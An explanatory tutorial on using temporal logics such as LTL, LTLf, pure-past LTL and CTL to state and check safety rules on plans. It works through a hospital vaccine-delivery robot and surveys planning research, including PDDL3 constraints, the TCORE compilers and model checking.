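# Temporal logic for stating and checking safety requirements on plans

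## Plans, traces and what counts as a safety requirement

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. A formula can state that something will happen, that it never will, or that one thing will not happen before another. The logician Arthur Prior built systems of this kind in the 1950s, and Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977. Engineers have since used it to write requirements on circuits, programs and robots in a form that an algorithm can check. It is useful in planning, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time, because a plan can reach its goal and still do damage on the way.

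### A planning problem and two plans that solve it

The simplest setting is classical planning. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) defines it with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent does action a in state s. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Everything else stays the same. A planning problem also has a starting state and a set of goal states. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions chosen before execution. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state is a goal state.

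Suppose a hospital robot carries vaccines in a cooled drawer. A state records where the robot is (pharmacy, ward or dock), whether the drawer is open, whether a nurse has badged in at the robot's card reader, and whether the nurse has the vaccines. The robot can open the drawer whenever it is at the ward and the drawer is shut. It starts at the pharmacy, and the goal is for the nurse to have the vaccines and the drawer to be shut again. Here are two plans that reach the goal.

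| Step | Plan A | True afterwards | Plan B | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive to ward | at ward | drive to ward | at ward |
| 2 | wait for badge | at ward, badged | open drawer | at ward, open |
| 3 | open drawer | at ward, badged, open | wait for badge | at ward, badged, open |
| 4 | hand over | at ward, badged, open, delivered | hand over | at ward, badged, open, delivered |
| 5 | shut drawer | at ward, badged, delivered | shut drawer | at ward, badged, delivered |

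The plans contain the same five actions and end in the same state, so a test of the last state gives the same result for both. But after step 2 of Plan B, the drawer is open and no nurse has badged in, so on a real ward anyone passing could take what is inside.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave early examples of the same problem. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software robot, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint called *dont-disturb*, under which no step of a plan may make false a condition that held at the start. They also proposed a weaker constraint, *restore*, which lets the condition lapse if it holds again at the end, and intended it for tasks such as hanging up phones and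 closing drawers. *Restore* is too weak for the vaccine drawer because Plan B shuts the drawer by the end. *Dont-disturb* applied to "the drawer is shut" is too strong because it also rules out Plan A. *Dont-disturb* works when applied to "the drawer is shut or a nurse has badged in", since Plan A keeps that condition true in every state and Plan B breaks it at step 2.

Weld and Etzioni considered using a general temporal logic instead but rejected it as computationally intractable. Twelve years later Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added a small set of temporal operators, including *always*, *sometime* and *sometime-before*, to PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions. Until then a plan had been valid if its final state satisfied the goal, whereas in PDDL3 the goal is evaluated over the whole sequence of states. Gerevini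 and Long also let the modeller attach such constraints to the domain itself, to express safety conditions and operating procedures that every plan must respect even though they are not physical limits. The drawer requirement fits this description, since the drawer's motor works whether or not anyone has badged in.

### Traces, labels and policies

A *trace* is the sequence of states that one execution produces. To apply logic to a trace, one chooses *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false in a state, such as "the drawer is open". A *labelling* then maps each state to the propositions true in it. The "true afterwards" columns in the table are labels. The labelling leaves out everything else that happens on a real ward.

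A formula built from these propositions is true or false of a trace, and logicians write σ ⊨ φ when the trace σ satisfies the formula φ. To find out whether the drawer opened before a nurse badged in, one reads the labels from the first state onward and looks for "open" without an earlier "badged". Plan A's trace passes and Plan B's fails at the third state, counting the starting state as the first. The formula and its labelling together make up a *specification*, and the labelling deserves as much suspicion as the formula. If the card reader accepts a stolen card and the labelling counts that as a nurse badging in, the trace satisfies the formula and the thief has the vaccines. (Usage varies here. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, call the sequence of states a path and keep "trace" for the sequence of labels.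 Little hangs on it, since no formula can distinguish two states with the same labels.)

A plan fixes its actions in advance, which works as long as every action has one outcome. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* lists things that can go wrong, such as a gripper slipping on a doorknob, a locked door, or a navigation error that takes the robot to the wrong room. The slides also describe a harbour where the action "park" may leave a container in either of two parking areas or in a transit area. No single sequence of actions covers what to do next in every case, so the agent needs a *policy*, which is a rule that picks the next action from the present state or from the history so far. A sensible policy for the vaccine robot would ask again if the reader refuses a card, and drive home if nobody comes. A *learned policy* is one produced by training.

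In a deterministic model, a plan has exactly one trace. A policy in an uncertain world has many, and which one occurs depends on the nurse, the corridor and chance. "Satisfies" therefore has two senses. Whether a trace satisfies a formula depends only on that trace, while a model, in the usual reading, satisfies the formula only if all of its traces do.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties to be proved about a program into safety and liveness. A safety property is that something will not happen, and a liveness property is that something must happen. These generalise two older requirements for programs meant to run once and stop, namely that the program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. His first worked example of safety was a message buffer between two processes, where the sender must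 never put a message into a full buffer or the receiver take one from an empty buffer. He took the names from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent systems in which both words have other technical meanings.

The 1977 definitions were informal. In Lamport (2024), *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he dates the rigorous version of safety to his own work in 1984, and credits the rigorous version of liveness to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Alpern and Schneider treat a property P as a set of infinite traces, namely the acceptable ones. A plan that ends still fits, because they repeat its last state for ever. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a trace σ. Then P is a safety property if

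for every σ not in P there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ is not in P.

In words, every violation is already visible in some finite beginning, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if

for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

Here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair.

The rule that the drawer must not open before a nurse badges in is a safety property. Any trace that breaks it has a first state in which the drawer is open and no nurse has yet badged in, and no later state can undo the violation. The rule that the drawer stays shut until a nurse badges in means the same thing in conversation, but not in temporal logic, where *until* by convention also requires that a nurse eventually badges in. If the robot waits at the ward forever with its drawer shut and no nurse badges in, the trace violates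 the *until* rule. Yet no finite part of that trace is a violation, since a nurse might always badge in at the next state, so the *until* rule is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because once the drawer has opened too early, nothing that follows can satisfy the rule.

Alpern and Schneider use *until* as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. They show that it is the intersection of a safety property (the drawer does not open before a nurse badges in) and a liveness property (a nurse eventually badges in), and they prove that every property is an intersection of this kind. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of every trace whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a trace in P. Let L be the set of all traces except those that are in P̄ but not in P. Then P̄ ∩ L = P, and L is a liveness property. For the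 *until* rule, P̄ adds exactly the traces where no nurse badges in and the drawer never opens, and L excludes them.

Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that decreases as the system runs and cannot decrease forever. Someone watching the robot in the middle of a delivery may see it violate a safety property, but can never see it violate a liveness property, because it could still satisfy that property later. Someone with a complete plan and a model that predicts its effects exactly can refute either kind of property.

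The technical distinction between safety and liveness has little to do with harm. "The robot never plays music in the corridor" is a safety property, while "the patient eventually gets the vaccine" is a liveness property whose failure could kill someone. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, requiring that the drawer eventually be closed each time it is opened is a liveness property, but requiring that it be closed within 30 seconds is a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the 30 seconds have passed.

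### Five rules and four questions

The hospital wants five things of its robot, and each calls for a somewhat different language.

| Rule | In plain words | What the language has to handle | A logic that does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge rule | The drawer must not open before a nurse badges in. | The order of events | Linear temporal logic (LTL) |
| Dock rule | The robot must always be able to get back to its dock. | Many possible futures | Computation tree logic (CTL) |
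| Rare-error rule | A wrong badge acceptance must be rare. | Chances | Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) |
| 30-second rule | Each opening must end within 30 seconds. | Clock time | Metric temporal logic (MTL) |
| Temperature rule | The drawer must not exceed 8 °C. | A changing quantity | Signal temporal logic (STL) |

A trace records what the robot did but not what it could have done. If a robot stands on the ward all day, it may have had a clear way home throughout, or a fire door may have shut it in since nine o'clock, and the trace can look identical in both cases. The dock rule treats these cases differently, so it is not a property of single traces. The definitions of safety and liveness above do not apply to it, because in that tradition a correctness property is, as Lamport puts it in his retrospective, true or false of an individual execution.

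The rare-error rule fails to be a property of single traces for another reason. It limits the total probability of traces that contain a wrong acceptance, so one such trace cannot show whether the rule holds. Checking the rule also requires a numerical limit for "rare".

The table of plans shows that step 4 follows step 3, but not whether a second or an hour passed between them. The order of steps is enough to check the badge rule, but checking the 30-second rule also requires the elapsed time.

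A changing quantity such as temperature can be reduced to a true-or-false proposition, such as "above 8 °C", and the simplest logic is then enough. But a drawer at 8.1 °C then gets the same label as one at 25 °C, and a drawer at 7.9 °C gets the same label as one at 3 °C.

A single requirement may raise several of these questions together. For example, "the chance that an opening lasts longer than 30 seconds must be below 1%" needs both probabilities and a clock. The questions also arise outside the toy robot example. Humphrey and colleagues wrote drone missions in LTL and ended by listing what their approach did not yet handle, including hard timing constraints, probabilistic specifications and the continuous dynamics of the aircraft.

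### Checking a trace, checking a model, finding a plan

Checking a single trace is the easy case. Given a plan and a deterministic model, one computes the states in order, labels them and evaluates the formula. This requires no search, and the result applies only to that trace.

*Model checking* covers every trace of a model. The algorithm takes a formula and a mathematical model of the system, finite in the basic case, and decides whether the model satisfies the formula. If it does not, the algorithm usually returns a counterexample, a trace that shows how the violation happens. Safety properties can be checked without trying each trace separately, even when a model has infinitely many. The University of Washington lecture *Model Checking* reduces all safety verification to reachability, meaning whether the system can get from its starting state into an error state. Where the error depends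 on the past, one adds memory to the state. Lamport notes that with enough extra variables any safety property becomes an invariant. The vaccine robot's state already includes whether a nurse has badged in, so it needs no extra memory. With three locations and three yes-or-no facts, there are at most 24 states to visit. The search finds one where the drawer is open and no nurse has badged in. The counterexample is "drive to ward, open drawer", which is how Plan B begins.

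If the search finds no violation, the rule holds in the model. Whether it also holds on the ward depends on how accurately the model represents the ward, and Nau warns that a planning model is unlikely to be perfect.

*Synthesis* means finding a plan that satisfies the specification. A model checker can do this by checking the negated specification, which holds only if every trace violates the original. If it doesn't hold, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies the original, and we can read the plan off it. For the robot, the checker tests whether it is true that no trace both keeps the badge rule and delivers the vaccines, and Plan A is a counterexample.

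Humphrey and colleagues tried synthesis on four drones that had to arrive at one point from different angles at the same moment. On a 5-by-5 grid with four constraints keeping pairs of drones apart, a method based on binary decision diagrams (a compact way of storing large sets of states) took 492 seconds, and one based on a satisfiability solver took 0.277 seconds. Without those constraints, the solver-based method was slower. So there is no general answer to how long synthesis takes, even for one model and two closely related formulas.

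The trick also assumes that the planner controls everything that happens. A counterexample is a single trace that meets the specification, and if the nurse may or may not come, the robot can't be sure of following that trace. It then needs a policy that meets the specification whatever the nurse does. In *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, Nau (2025) says that one reason to model several outcomes of an action without attaching probabilities to them is that we may want a guarantee for all the outcomes, including the unlikely ones.

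## Rules about the order of events: linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about the future to *and*, *or* and *not*. "Linear" means that each moment has only one next moment, so a formula is about a single trace. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted to reason about programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final answer to check. He built his logic around invariance (a condition holds throughout every execution) and eventuality (whenever p holds, q holds then or later). He also mentioned a requirement that goes beyond both: if user A asks for a resource before user B does, B should not get it before A. The badge rule is similar, since it forbids one event until another has happened. Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues (1980), in *On the temporal analysis of fairness*, analysed such requirements and added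 the operator *until* to express them.

### Syntax and semantics

The grammar of LTL is short. A formula is an atomic proposition p, or a combination of smaller formulas:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Its truth depends on the position i in an infinite trace s₀ s₁ s₂ …:

- p is true at i if the labelling makes p true in sᵢ.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true at i if both parts are.
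- X φ ("next φ") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") is true at i if φ₂ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ₁ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F ¬φ. Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. *Weak until*, φ₁ W φ₂, is short for (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ G φ₁, so it is also true if φ₁ holds forever and φ₂ never does. In *Proving Precedence Properties*, Manna and Pnueli call this operator *unless* and use it as the basis of their method for proving rules about order.

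The badge rule in LTL is

¬open W badged.

The formula's form shows that it is a safety property. According to *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, every formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are weak until and next and negation applies only to atomic propositions.

The formula allows the drawer to be open in the same state in which "badged" first becomes true, because "not open" only has to hold before that state. It also sets no limits after a nurse has badged in, so one badge in the morning permits every opening for the rest of the day. Neither point matters for Plans A and B, because in both the robot does one thing at a time and makes one delivery.

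The meaning of the label "badged" also matters. In the robot's model, "badged" stays true once it is true, which makes the weak-until formula equivalent to G(¬open ∨ badged). If the label meant "a card is on the reader now" instead, Plan A would still satisfy the weak-until formula, but it would violate the *always* formula as soon as the nurse took the card away.

### What changes when the trace ends

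The semantics above is defined for infinite traces, but plans are finite. Alpern and Schneider dealt with this by repeating the last state for ever. Planning researchers more often use LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but is interpreted over a finite trace s₀ … sₙ. The position j at which an *until* comes true must lie within the trace, and X φ is true at i only if i < n and φ is true at i + 1. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) observed that AI researchers had been using LTL on finite traces with little discussion of how this changes the meaning of formulas.

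Some formulas have a very different meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p happens again and again without end, and F G p means that p holds for ever from some point on. On a finite trace, both mean only that p is true at the last step. G F p requires F p to be true at the last step, and since no steps follow it, p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, then every step has a p at or after it. F G p requires p to hold from some step to the end, and that step can be the last one. So if an engineer writes "always eventually at the dock" for a robot that should visit its dock regularly, any plan that ends at the dock will pass, even if the robot was away all day.

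Putting an implication between the two operators usually avoids the problem. For example, G(ward → F dock) requires a visit to the dock after each visit to the ward. It is true of a trace that goes from ward to dock to pharmacy, so it is not just a condition on the last step. But G(open → F ¬open) is still equivalent to "the drawer is shut at the last step".

*Next* causes a different difficulty. Suppose someone writes the badge rule one step at a time, as G(¬badged → X ¬open), meaning that while no nurse has badged in, the drawer is shut at the next step. This formula correctly accepts Plan A and rejects Plan B, but it also rejects a harmless plan in which the robot drives to the ward, finds nobody and drives home with its drawer shut. At the last step of that plan, no nurse has badged in, and X ¬open is false because there is no next step. Replacing X with *weak next* fixes this. Weak next,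 written N φ, is short for ¬X ¬φ and is true at the last step whatever φ is. The two kinds of next are equivalent on infinite traces, so formulas copied from work on programs that never stop are prone to this error.

### From a formula to an automaton

To check a rule while a plan is still growing, a planner needs to know what each partial trace has settled so far. An automaton provides this. It reads the trace one state at a time and remembers only which of finitely many automaton states it is in. For weak until, the construction starts from an equivalence:

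φ₁ W φ₂ ≡ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ N(φ₁ W φ₂))

Filling in the current labels in a formula leaves the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the badge rule, if "badged" is true, nothing remains. If neither "badged" nor "open" is true, the original formula remains. If "open" is true without "badged", the remainder is *false*. These three remainders are the states of the automaton, named *cleared*, *waiting* and *violated*. The automaton starts in *waiting* and never leaves *cleared* or *violated*. It accepts a trace if it is in *waiting* or *cleared* when the trace ends.

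| State of the trace | Plan A: labels | Automaton | Plan B: labels | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | neither | waiting | neither | waiting |
| After step 1 | neither | waiting | neither | waiting |
| After step 2 | badged | cleared | open | violated |
| After step 3 | badged, open | cleared | badged, open | violated |
| After step 4 | badged, open | cleared | badged, open | violated |
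| After step 5 | badged | cleared | badged | violated |

The automaton for the stronger formula ¬open U badged has the same states and moves, but *waiting* is not an accepting state, because *until* also requires that a nurse badges in.

*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) gives an algorithm for the general case. Each automaton state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. When a formula can come true in more than one way, the automaton may have several possible next states, which makes it *nondeterministic*. It accepts a trace if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state. With n subformulas there are up to 2ⁿ sets, so the automaton's size can be exponential in the length of the formula. A *deterministic* automaton has exactly one next state at each step. Each of its states represents a set of states the nondeterministic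 automaton could be in, so its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Temporal rules in planners

Weld and Etzioni's two constraints from 1994 can be written in LTLf. Let *last* stand for ¬X true, which holds only at the last step. Then *dont-disturb*(C) is C → G C, and *restore*(C) is C → F(*last* ∧ C), with one copy of the formula for each object that C could be about. Weld and Etzioni rank *dont-disturb* above direct orders and *restore* below them. The agent must therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a *dont-disturb* constraint, but *restore*(C) lapses if the goal contradicts C.

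Both formulas begin with "C →" because they constrain the plan only if C was true at the start. If a file that should be private is already readable, the agent need not fix it. Weld and Etzioni chose this so that no set of *dont-disturb* constraints could be contradictory, since a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. The drawback is that a robot that finds the drawer open may shut it and open it again without violating *dont-disturb*(shut).

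Their planner enforces the constraints as it builds the plan. Whenever it considers a new action, it computes when that action would break a constraint. Opening the drawer breaks "shut or badged" unless a nurse has badged in, so the planner must either reject the action or add a subgoal that makes "badged" true first. Weld and Etzioni call adding the subgoal *evasion*, and it leads to the order of actions in Plan A.

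In the second half of the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza took the more general approach that Weld and Etzioni had rejected as intractable, and let the goal be a temporal formula. An example of such a *temporally extended goal* is "deliver the vaccines, then return to the dock, and keep the badge rule throughout". Their planner, TLPlan, used *formula progression*. After each state it rewrote the formula into what the rest of the plan still had to satisfy, as in the three cases above, and abandoned the partial plan if the result was *false*.

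PDDL3 has the same semantics as TLPlan for its temporal operators, but Gerevini and Long did not let modellers nest the operators freely. They supplied some common combinations ready-made. Apart from the operators with time limits, which belong with rules about deadlines, and a condition on the final state, there are five:

| Constraint | When a trace satisfies it | In LTLf | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
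| always φ | φ is true in every state | G φ | safety |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true in at most one unbroken run of states | G(φ → (φ W G ¬φ)) | safety |
| sometime-before φ ψ | every state with φ has an earlier state with ψ | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) | safety |
| sometime φ | φ is true in some state | F φ | liveness |
| sometime-after φ ψ | every state with φ has ψ then or later | G(φ → F ψ) | liveness |

The badge rule becomes (sometime-before (open) (badged)). This is slightly stricter than ¬open W badged because the badge must come in an earlier state, not the same one.

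A modeller can also mark a constraint as a *preference* with a penalty. A plan that violates a preference is still valid, so a rule that must never be broken has to be a hard constraint. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, each unit of fuel adds ten points to the penalty and a missed visit to Paris adds one, so a plan scores better if it skips Paris to save a single unit. The number of violations also depends on how the preference is written. If a single preference requires all tourists to see Paris, there is one violation however many of them miss it, whereas with a separate preference for each tourist, there is one for every tourist who misses it.

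### Compiling the rules away

Most planners accept only classical planning problems, but they can still handle temporal rules if one translates, or *compiles*, the rules into extra preconditions and effects. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) introduced TCORE, a compiler that does this for the five constraints without building an automaton.

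It relies on *regression*, the technique behind Weld and Etzioni's evasion. The regression R(φ, a) is the condition that must hold before action a for φ to hold after it. To compute it, one replaces every atom f in φ by

Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)),

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which a makes f false. In words, f is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action leaves it alone. For the robot, R(open, open drawer) is *true*, R(open, shut drawer) is *false*, and R(open, drive) is just "open".

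TCORE also adds *monitoring atoms*, extra propositions that record what has happened so far. For the badge rule it adds one, "seen-badged", which is false at the start. It then gives every action a an effect and a precondition:

- effect: if R(badged, a) holds, "seen-badged" becomes true;
- precondition: not both R(open, a) and ¬seen-badged.

Simplifying removes most of this. "Wait for badge" gains the effect "seen-badged", and "Open drawer" gains it as a precondition. The other actions don't change, because none of them can open the drawer or register a badge. The second action of Plan B is impossible in the compiled problem, and any ordinary planner will find Plan A or another plan that obeys the rule.

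Bonassi and colleagues treat the table's safety constraints this way, so the planner blocks a violation immediately. For each of the two liveness constraints, TCORE instead adds an atom that records whether the constraint is currently satisfied, and makes that atom part of the goal. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

The tests of TCORE used 416 problems from five domains of a planning competition, each with constraints that some known plan satisfied. With TCORE, the planner LAMA solved 311 of them within 30 minutes each. It solved 235 with an older compiler that uses automata, and OPTIC, the best of three planners that handle the constraints directly, solved 228. But in one domain, TPP, LAMA solved 58 problems with the automaton-based compiler and only 22 with TCORE. TCORE has to *ground* the problem first, which means writing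 out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could apply to, and on several TPP problems it did not finish this step.

In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) removed this step. Their LiftedTCORE performs regression on actions that still contain variables. For example, after the agent puts down block b, block 1 is on the table if b is block 1 or if block 1 was already on the table. The condition "b is block 1" replaces a separate copy of the action for each block.

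Their other compiler, LCC, doesn't use regression. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action and checks each rule one step late. In the robot example, the planner can open the drawer too early, but no action can follow. An extra action, *fin*, checks the last state. The delay is harmless during planning, but on a real ward a check this late would come after the drawer had been opened.

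Mantenoglou and colleagues compared the compilers on 280 new problems in the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition. Half had constraints about particular objects, and the other half had constraints with "for all" or "there exists". The ends of each range below are the averages for the two halves.

| | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | LCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 245 | 238 | 246 |
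| Actions after compilation | about 21,000 | 7 | 8 |
| Effects after compilation | 95,000–96,000 | 58–60 | 63–67 |
| Compilation time (seconds) | 4.5–6.0 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.003 |

The compiled problems were far smaller, but the number of solved problems hardly changed. One reason is that LAMA grounds its input anyway, and the domains suit planners that do. Planners that work without grounding would benefit more, but they have only limited support for the complex preconditions and conditional effects that the compilers produce. LCC's delay also slows search. Among the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both lifted compilers, planning was faster with LiftedTCORE in 161. On an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, the original TCORE did best, because a lifted action has to carry every constraint that any of its copies might affect.

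### Worst-case costs, and rules about the past

In theory, adding LTLf to classical planning makes it little harder, because classical planning is already PSPACE-complete. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) show that deciding whether any finite trace satisfies a given LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete too. An algorithm can do this with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formula, but all known algorithms may take exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness half of the result by encoding a planning problem as an LTLf formula that some trace satisfies exactly when a plan exists.

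Planning takes more computation when actions have several possible outcomes. A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions for the same event, and the right choice may depend on how the trace continues. If the robot can't control the nurse's behaviour, she may act in a way that makes the chosen transition wrong. The planner then needs a deterministic automaton, whose size may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

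De Giacomo and Vardi's synthesis paper treats the next step as a game between the agent and its environment. The algorithm starts with the set of accepting states and repeatedly adds every state from which the agent has a move that leads into the set whatever the environment does. The agent can guarantee the formula if the set eventually includes the starting state. This takes time linear in the number of automaton states, so the main computational difficulty is the size of the automaton. If the formula combines the badge rule with "eventually delivered" and the nurse may stay away forever, the set never includes the starting state, so no policy can guarantee success.

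One exponential disappears if the formula is about the past. *Pure-past LTL* replaces next and until with *yesterday* (Y φ: there was a previous step, and φ was true then) and *since* (φ₁ S φ₂: φ₂ was true at some step up to now, and φ₁ has been true at every step after it). O φ ("once") means that φ is or was true, and H φ ("historically") that it has always been true. One evaluates such a formula at the last step, looking back. The badge rule becomes

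H(open → O badged).

*Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) reports that pure-past LTL can express exactly what LTLf can, but that its deterministic automata are at most singly exponential in size. This helps only when people can state a rule briefly in terms of the past from the start, because translating a rule already written in LTLf may take triply exponential time with the best known methods.

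Rules about permission are often of this kind. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a passenger who must pay a new fare before each bus ride. The same pattern closes the gap that let one morning badge cover the whole day. Let "swipe" be true only in the state just after a card is read, and "opening" only in the state where the drawer has just opened. Then

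H(opening → Y(¬opening S swipe))

requires a swipe before each opening, with no other opening in between.

De Giacomo and colleagues also compile such goals for ordinary planners, again without an automaton. They use the fact that φ₁ S φ₂ is true now if φ₂ is true now, or if φ₁ is true now and φ₁ S φ₂ was true one step ago. The compiled problem therefore needs only one extra true-or-false value for each *yesterday* and *since* in the formula, updated after every action. The badge rule needs two, one for whether a nurse had badged in by the previous step and one for whether a violation had already occurred. The compiled problem grows only polynomially, and the method also works when actions have several outcomes. Unlike TCORE, it does not change the preconditions and tests the formula only as a goal, so a planner may waste time extending a plan that has already broken a safety rule.

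### What LTLf cannot express

LTLf and its pure-past version cannot express some simple patterns, such as "at every even step the robot reports its position", with no condition on the odd steps. The formula report ∧ G(report → N ¬report) ∧ G(¬report → N report) requires reports at even steps, but it also forbids them at odd steps. De Giacomo and Vardi trace this limit to the classical result that LTLf can express exactly the properties that first-order logic can express about the order of steps. First-order logic cannot tell an even number of steps from an odd one. Regular expressions can, since (true; true)\* matches every sequence of even length.

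Their remedy is linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators. In LDLf the reporting rule is [(true; true)\*] report, meaning that "report" holds after every even number of steps. Satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf. An engineer can stay with LTLf by adding a proposition "even" to the model that switches between true and false at every step, and writing G(even → report).

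No such addition helps with the dock rule, which is about what the robot could do. De Giacomo and Vardi face the same limit when they write a planning problem as a formula. They can state that if the robot opens the drawer, the preconditions for opening it were true, but not that the robot is able to open it whenever those preconditions are true.

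## Rules about what remains possible: branching-time logic

The dock rule requires that the robot can always get back to its dock, whether or not it ever does. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL), which can express such rules. A CTL formula is true or false at a state in a model, and it can refer to all the futures that start from that state or to at least one of them.

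### Path quantifiers on a state graph

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* defines computation tree logic (CTL) on a graph with finitely many labelled states and arrows from each state to its possible next states. Every state needs at least one arrow, so a state in which the robot has stopped for good gets an arrow to itself. A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows. Unfolding the graph from one state gives an infinite tree of possible futures, which is the tree in the logic's name.

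In CTL every temporal operator comes directly after a *path quantifier*, either A ("on all paths") or E ("on at least one path"). In a state s:

- AX φ is true if φ is true in every next state, and EX φ if φ is true in at least one.
- A[φ₁ U φ₂] is true if φ₁ U φ₂ holds on every path from s, and E[φ₁ U φ₂] if it holds on at least one.
- AF φ is true if every path from s reaches a state where φ is true, and EF φ if at least one path does.
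- AG φ is true if φ is true in every state on every path from s, and EG φ if φ stays true along at least one path.

The operators in the last two lines are abbreviations. For example, EF φ is short for E[true U φ], and AG φ is short for ¬EF ¬φ.

The dock rule is

AG EF docked.

EF docked is true in a state if some path from it leads to the dock. AG EF docked requires this of every state the robot can reach.

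No LTL formula can express the dock rule, AG EF docked. The rule is true in a model with two states, dock and ward, in which the robot starts at the dock and can always either stay where it is or drive to the other place. A second model adds a one-way door that lets the robot into the ward but not out, which removes the arrow from ward to dock. The rule is false there, because the robot can reach the ward and no path leads back. Every trace of the second model is also a trace of the first, so any LTL formula that holds for all traces of the first model also holds for all traces of the second, but the dock rule holds only in the first. The nearest LTL formula, G F docked, is too strict, since it requires the robot to keep returning to the dock and so fails even in the first model.

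A plan can therefore keep the badge rule but break the dock rule. If the ward has a one-way door, Plan A still opens the drawer only after a nurse has badged in, but its first step takes the robot somewhere it can't leave. The plan's trace doesn't show this, so a checker can compute EF docked for every state of the full graph, store the result as a label "can-return", and test G can-return on the trace. With an ordinary door, Plan A passes, although it ends on the ward and never visits the dock.

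### What LTL can state and CTL cannot

The LTL formula F G shut requires the drawer to stay shut from some point on. Suppose the robot may wait with its drawer shut for any length of time, possibly for ever. It may also open the drawer once, after which it shuts it and never opens it again. Every trace satisfies F G shut. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG shut, is false, because on the path where the robot waits for ever, opening the drawer remains possible at every moment. No other CTL formula is equivalent to F G shut either.

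CTL also has difficulty with *fairness*, the assumption that certain things keep happening. For example, an engineer may want to prove that the nurse gets the vaccines on every path where the card reader works infinitely often. Clarke and colleagues note that CTL cannot express this, so they modified the logic to make its quantifiers, A and E, range only over paths that visit each of several chosen sets of states infinitely often.

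The logic CTL\*, which Emerson and Joseph Halpern defined in 1983, contains both CTL and LTL. It does not require a quantifier before each temporal operator. The drawer rule can therefore be written A F G shut, and a single formula can combine it with AG EF docked.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Path quantifiers can also describe what a policy guarantees when actions have several possible outcomes. In this kind of model, γ(s, a) is a set of possible next states, without probabilities. According to *Planning Based on Model Checking* (Nau, 2012), such a model is useful when accurate probabilities are unavailable or calculating with them would introduce errors.

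Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of solution in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. They call these solutions plans, but each is a policy, since the next action depends on the state. The formulas below apply to the graph of everything that can happen under the policy, with execution stopping at the goal.

| Kind | Which executions reach the goal | In CTL | For the vaccine robot |
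|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one | EF goal | Ask for a badge once and give up if nobody comes. |
| Strong | all | AF goal | None exists if the nurse may stay away for ever. |
| Strong cyclic | all fair ones | AG EF goal | Keep asking until a nurse badges in. |

An execution is fair here if it does not stay in a loop forever when some outcome would take it out. A strong cyclic plan is guaranteed to reach its goal only if its executions are fair. If the card reader is broken, for example, the robot will keep asking indefinitely.

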